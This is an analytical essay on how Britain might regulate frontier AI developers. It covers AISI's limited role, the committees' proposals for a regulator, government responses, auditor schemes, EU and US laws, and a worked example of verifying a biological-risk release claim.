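AISI is part of the government, and no Act of Parliament defines its job or protects its existence. It has defined its own role narrowly. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, it said early on that it would not "designate any particular AI system as 'safe'" or take responsibility for release decisions. In 2024, MPs asked it to publish which models it had tested, a summary of the results and whether it had asked for changes. Publishing its requests for changes would be especially useful, because readers could then see how often a developer had ignored AISI.

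AISI is well funded for a body of its kind. The Associated Press reports that its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, so AISI's is about $80 million. In 2025 AISI said it had more than 100 technical staff. November's Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to 10 Downing Street, which did not say how much would go to AISI.

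British regulators with legal powers tend to have much less money than AISI, which has no power to require anything. The chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February that the commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, equivalent to a 35% cut (Computer Weekly, *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*). AISI has more than three times as much. MLex, a regulatory news service, covered a report in July 2026 that praised AISI's technical capacity but called the institute disconnected from regulatory action, which left a gap between finding a risk and preventing it.

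### Two committees and two regulators

The Commons committee proposes closing that gap with a new regulator, separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the proposed regulator could require independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. The committee wants a bill to create the regulator in the next parliamentary session.

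An alternative is to give the powers to AISI. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) calls AISI well positioned to be the regulator because it already has the technical expertise. Giving AISI the powers would save time and avoid having two public bodies compete for the same few specialists in Britain. But engineers may speak less freely to AISI's researchers if they can stop the product. AISI also makes mistakes, such as the misconfigured router in its Zero Energy test, and a separate regulator could ask someone else to check AISI's results before acting on them.

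On balance, the committee's separation seems right, provided the law prevents the regulator from leaving a warning unanswered. The law could require the regulator to respond in writing to any serious warning from AISI within, say, ten working days, and to give reasons if it decides not to act.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights proposes a much broader body. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it describes AI systems that profile prisoners, flag workers for discipline and scan faces in public without consent. It complains that developers can pass liability to the less powerful organisations that deploy their systems, and that no single body coordinates regulation. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the committee wants one independent statutory body to receive concerns about AI, write codes of practice, set transparency requirements and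 impose sanctions. According to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor's *AI & Human Rights* (2026), the body could also test systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones.

Ludlam and colleagues, who are lawyers, doubt that one body could know enough about every sector, since AI in a hospital raises different problems from AI in a solicitor's office. Computer Weekly counts at least 13 British regulators with some responsibility for AI. Those that gave evidence in February agreed with Ludlam and colleagues, and preferred a coordinating body to a single super-regulator. A bill that Lord Holmes first introduced in 2023 would create a statutory AI Authority to coordinate regulators, look for gaps and monitor systemic risks (Holmes, 2026, *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*).

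Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the human rights committee, replied that nobody would do without a medicines regulator, even though medicines also raise privacy and human rights issues that other bodies deal with.

Her comparison is more convincing for frontier models than for AI in general. Regulators of hospitals and banks have no advantage in judging whether a model helps novices make a pathogen, but an equality regulator knows more than a pathogen specialist about software that ranks job applicants. Britain could reasonably have a small regulator for frontier developers and leave most other uses of AI to existing regulators, giving them more money and someone to coordinate them. A single body with both jobs might spend most of its time on those other uses, because far more organisations use AI than build frontier models.

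### The Government's position

In January 2025 the Government accepted that AI needed its own legislation. It said it would soon consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). It also planned to put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary collaboration with developers. This would have made AISI harder to abolish, but would not have given it any power over a company that declined to collaborate. No bill had followed by the end of November 2026.

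Ministers meanwhile defended the existing regulators. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued in written answers that because AI is a general-purpose technology, most systems should be regulated at the point of use, and that expert regulators are best placed to do it (Westminster Brief). He promised to act where evidence showed that more was needed. The Information Commissioner's Office gave this approach some support, telling the human rights committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation" (Mondaq, *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*).

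This argument works well for a bank's lending software, because the bank's regulator understands lending and can inspect the bank. It doesn't work for the claim that a new frontier model is safe to release. The Information Commissioner's Office, the equality commission and the media regulator Ofcom have no power to approve or refuse an AI product in advance. A regulator at the point of use can act only once the model is in use, and by then anyone who wanted to misuse it could have had it for weeks. Narayan's wording allows for an exception, since he said "the vast majority" of systems and Labour's manifesto was about a handful of companies.

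The Government's tone changed in the autumn of 2026. In a letter to the Commons committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that ministers were examining how existing institutions needed to respond and were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". But the Government had rejected an emergency "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. At the end of November the Prime Minister announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and repeated the offer of AISI's help to companies that want it.

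By 1 December the Government had not responded to the human rights committee. Ministers had two months to reply (Rijo, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, 2026), and the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) complains that they missed the deadline of 14 November. The same two-month rule gives them until 18 January 2027 to answer the Commons committee.

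The Government has put more effort into an international agreement. It hopes the G20 will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027 (dates from IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). Before the preceding G20 meeting, in Miami, AISI is due to publish proposed technical standards for discussion. Standards would give future auditors and certifiers something they need to measure companies against, but a company can ignore a standard until a law or contract requires it.

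A year is also a long time to wait. If models' hacking abilities kept doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, they would grow almost sixfold between the Prime Minister's announcement and the Manchester summit. Each government would still have to pass its own laws after the summit. The Commons committee asked ministers to publish their G20 objectives within three months, by 18 February, and said that the search for agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

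### Accrediting and paying private verifiers

The Government published its main plan for private checking, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, in September 2025, before either committee's report. "Assurance" here means checking an AI system and reporting on it to people who need to trust it. The department promised to bring together a group to draft a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on the information that assessors need from companies. It saw these as groundwork for certifying assessors as a profession, and set aside £11 million for new methods. The Commons committee thinks assurance could become a major British export.

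The roadmap could help a hospital find a competent person to check software it is thinking of buying. It would do little about a frontier developer that prefers not to give outsiders access, because a certificate of competence doesn't give its holder a right of access.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a US federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors against minimum standards, assign them to audits and help pay for the audits from industry fees. Developers would no longer choose their auditors, so auditors would have less reason to compete by being lenient. The Federation prefers this to direct checking by an agency because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of American agencies.

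The plan's weakness is that the fees would be voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could stay out. If six companies each paid a sixth of the clearinghouse's income, any one of them could also threaten to leave after a harsh audit. British legislators could copy the plan's way of assigning auditors but make the fees compulsory. If the system cost £60 million a year, about what AISI costs now, six companies paying equal shares would each owe £10 million. That is trivial for the largest developers but noticeable for a company near SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, so a levy proportional to revenue would be fairer.

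### What other governments require

The EU has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access through the model's interface or to its source code. It can also require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that breaks the rules or obstructs an evaluation can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

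For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. By the simple model of deterrence, that fine would deter a €50 million fraud if the chance of detection and punishment were above about one in twelve. The Commission still has to find the fraud and be willing to impose the maximum. The Act's duties also depend on selling a model in the EU, so the Commission has much less power over a model that a company keeps for its own staff in California. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

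In the United States, by contrast, California's SB 53 leaves companies to design their own precautions and then lets government bodies verify what they say, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report says that California still needs to strengthen its supply of evaluators, which is a serious weakness in a policy that depends on verification.

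Illinois has gone furthest towards compulsory checking. Its SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. An annual audit suits claims about a company's conduct, such as whether it kept to its own policy, better than claims about a particular release, because a developer might release and replace several models between audits.

California has since added two laws about the people who do the checking. SB 813 began as a proposal for the state to approve private bodies that would certify developers' precautions. Developers that held a certificate would get some protection from lawsuits. This protection would give them a reason to volunteer, but would make it harder for victims to win compensation if the certificate turned out to be wrong. AB 1405 centers on a public register of AI auditors, where the state can record complaints against them.

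At the federal level, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported at the time that the companies would police themselves. They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce these promises in court. The accord could still help a regulator abroad, which could ask a company that signed for its auditor's report and draw its own conclusions if the company refused.

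Australia has no comparable law in force. A parliamentary committee has recommended oversight of AI companies, with incidents reported promptly. The government decides whether to act on this, and in 2025 it abandoned an earlier plan for mandatory guardrails.

### Growth, experts and borders

Opponents of a British regulator often say that it would slow growth. The Commons committee itself calculates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. If that gain arrived evenly, output would rise by £40 billion a year, and having every AI product a month late would cost about £3.3 billion a year. Delays from checking frontier models would cost much less, because only the newest models would be late and firms could keep using older ones. Most firms also take far longer than a month to adopt a new model. The committee adds that many firms won't adopt AI at all unless they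 trust it, which may be true, but nobody has measured how much trust a regulator would create.

Delay within Parliament is a separate problem. A speaker in the Lords debate of 4 June wanted a short law that would give existing regulators a duty to apply common principles, and warned against repeating the Online Safety Act, with people still discussing the legislation seven years later (Parallel Parliament (2026)). A short law about frontier developers could address the same concern by setting out the regulator's powers and leaving test methods to codes that the regulator can revise.

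The shortage of experts is a harder problem, but Britain may not need many. Suppose six companies each make four major releases a year, and each release takes a team of five people six weeks to check. That is 720 weeks of work, or about 16 people working 45 weeks a year. Adding a resident team of six at each company would bring the total to 52. AISI already employs more technical staff than that, though they have other work to do. The experts the regulator needs could probably all earn more at a developer, so it would need freedom to pay well above civil service salaries, and a rule to stop staff from moving straight to a company they had just inspected.

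Most of the companies are also outside British jurisdiction. At a hearing in July, Liam Byrne noted that the United States had recently delayed Britain's access to certain advanced models. Narayan replied that Britain would build leverage by securing enough chips, buying them from more suppliers and developing its own products in areas such as chip design (Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026)). The Commons science committee warned the same month that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technology, according to MLex.

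A British regulator could set conditions for selling a model to British customers, as the EU does for its larger market. It could also question staff in Britain, including those at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. But it could directly pause only training runs in Britain. To stop a run elsewhere, such as in Texas, it would have to threaten to keep the finished model off the British market. The developer might ignore that threat, expecting the regulator not to carry it out because a ban would also hurt British businesses.

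### Compulsion and false reassurance

AISI's supporters fear that it would see less if the law required companies to give it access. Developers now give AISI unreleased models with the filters off, partly because its findings cannot stop a sale. If those findings could lead to a ban, a company's lawyers might insist on handing over only what the statute listed.

This would be a real loss, mostly affecting the companies that cooperate best. But relying on consent doesn't guarantee access either. In 2024 MPs were concerned that the institute might be having trouble getting models before release, and in December 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Commons committee METR's unredacted report. A legal minimum would help most with the least cooperative company, which a regulator has most reason to worry about.

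The law could keep some of the benefits of consent by letting AISI promise to keep confidential whatever companies volunteer for research, except evidence of a serious danger to the public, which it would have to pass to the regulator. Companies would know about this exception beforehand, and some would volunteer less as a result. Without it, however, AISI could learn of a grave danger and have to keep it from the only body able to act.

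A certificate can also make people less careful. Suppose developers make 20 safety claims a year, two of them false, and a verifier catches 80% of false claims. The number of models sold with false claims then falls fivefold, from two a year to an average of 0.4. But if buyers trust certified models enough to use them in five times as many dangerous settings, that improvement disappears. The Boeing 737 MAX was certified, and pilots and passengers had no reason to doubt its certificate.

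AISI avoids this danger by refusing to call anything safe. A regulator that permits or forbids a release can't entirely avoid it, because people will read permission as approval despite any disclaimers. It can reduce the danger by publishing the exact claim it checked, the model version, what the verifier could not see and when the finding expires. One advantage of wording such as "The regulator found no evidence that this version exceeds the limit for help with biological weapons" over "certified safe" is that it is less useful in an advertisement.

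### A release claim under the committee's plan

Suppose Parliament has passed the committee's bill, and a Californian developer wants to sell a new model in Britain. The developer claims that novices with the model and a search engine are at most two percentage points more likely than novices with only a search engine to complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for making a biological weapon.

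The regulator first needs to know whether its powers apply. The committee would place duties on developers of "designated high-risk systems", so the law has to specify who designates a system and by what test. A threshold of training compute is easy to apply before a model exists, but better methods would allow developers to build dangerous models with less compute than the threshold. A test of a model's abilities is a better guide to its danger, but someone has to run the test before the system can be designated. The law could require testing for models above a compute threshold and base designation on the results.

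Ministers then have to set the acceptable risk. If they publish a limit of two points, the developer's claim is the right one to check. The developer's figure becomes the limit by default if ministers publish nothing because none of them wants to put a number on the acceptable risk of biological attacks. The law could forbid the release of designated models until there is a limit, which would give ministers and companies a reason to act quickly.

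Next the developer submits its evidence and an independent evaluator checks it. The committee wants evaluators to have "meaningful access", but a company and an evaluator could argue for months about what that means. For this claim, access should include a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, the filters that customers will get, every trial the company ran and a cryptographic commitment to the weights. The statute also has to specify who appoints and pays the evaluator, because otherwise the developer will probably do both.

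The evaluator's test may well be inconclusive. Suppose it recruits 400 novices and gives half of them the model and the other half only a search engine. Thirteen of the 200 people with the model complete the tasks, compared with 8 of the 200 without it. The difference is 2.5 points, but the 95% interval runs from about −2 to +7, so the result is compatible with both a harmless model and one well over the limit. To reduce the margin of error to one point, the evaluator would need about 4,000 people in each group.

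The law therefore has to specify who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The committee puts the burden of proof on the company, so presumably the company loses. But if the regulator required the whole interval to lie below two points, even a model that gave no help at all would usually fail a trial of this size. With 8 successes in each group, the interval would still reach almost four points. To pass with the same success rate in both groups, the company would need about 740 people in each. To avoid accidentally banning every model, legislators would have to specify how sure the regulator must be and let it combine a trial like this with other evidence, such as expert attacks on the filters.

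AISI and the evaluator might interpret the same results differently. Under the committee's plan, the regulator decides, and companies and the public can challenge its decision. A court or tribunal would hear a company's appeal, but the law has to specify whether the model can be on sale in the meantime and what happens if the regulator misses its own deadline. Treating a missed deadline as approval would let an overworked regulator approve models it hasn't examined, while treating it as refusal would keep harmless products off the market.

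After the regulator allows a release, a material change would trigger a new assessment, but a developer may adjust its filters every few days. The law could require the developer to log every change and to report any that weakens a safeguard or gives the model a new kind of tool. The regulator could then check the log against the running system.

If a later test finds that the model exceeds the limit, the regulator can suspend the service. By then hospitals may depend on it, so the law should let the regulator restrict the dangerous functions first or order a return to an earlier version. None of these remedies works for a model whose weights the developer has published, because there is no service to suspend or restrict. For such a model, the regulator would have to decide before release and ask for stronger evidence than it would for a model it could recall.

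The developer's staff may also have been using the model for months before the company asked to sell it in Britain. The committee's safeguards are supposed to apply during development, but in this case the development happened in California. British law could bar the finished product if the company won't show how it contained and monitored the model earlier. A company that was careless internally may still have produced a model that passes every test, so Parliament would have to decide whether to refuse a safe product on those grounds.
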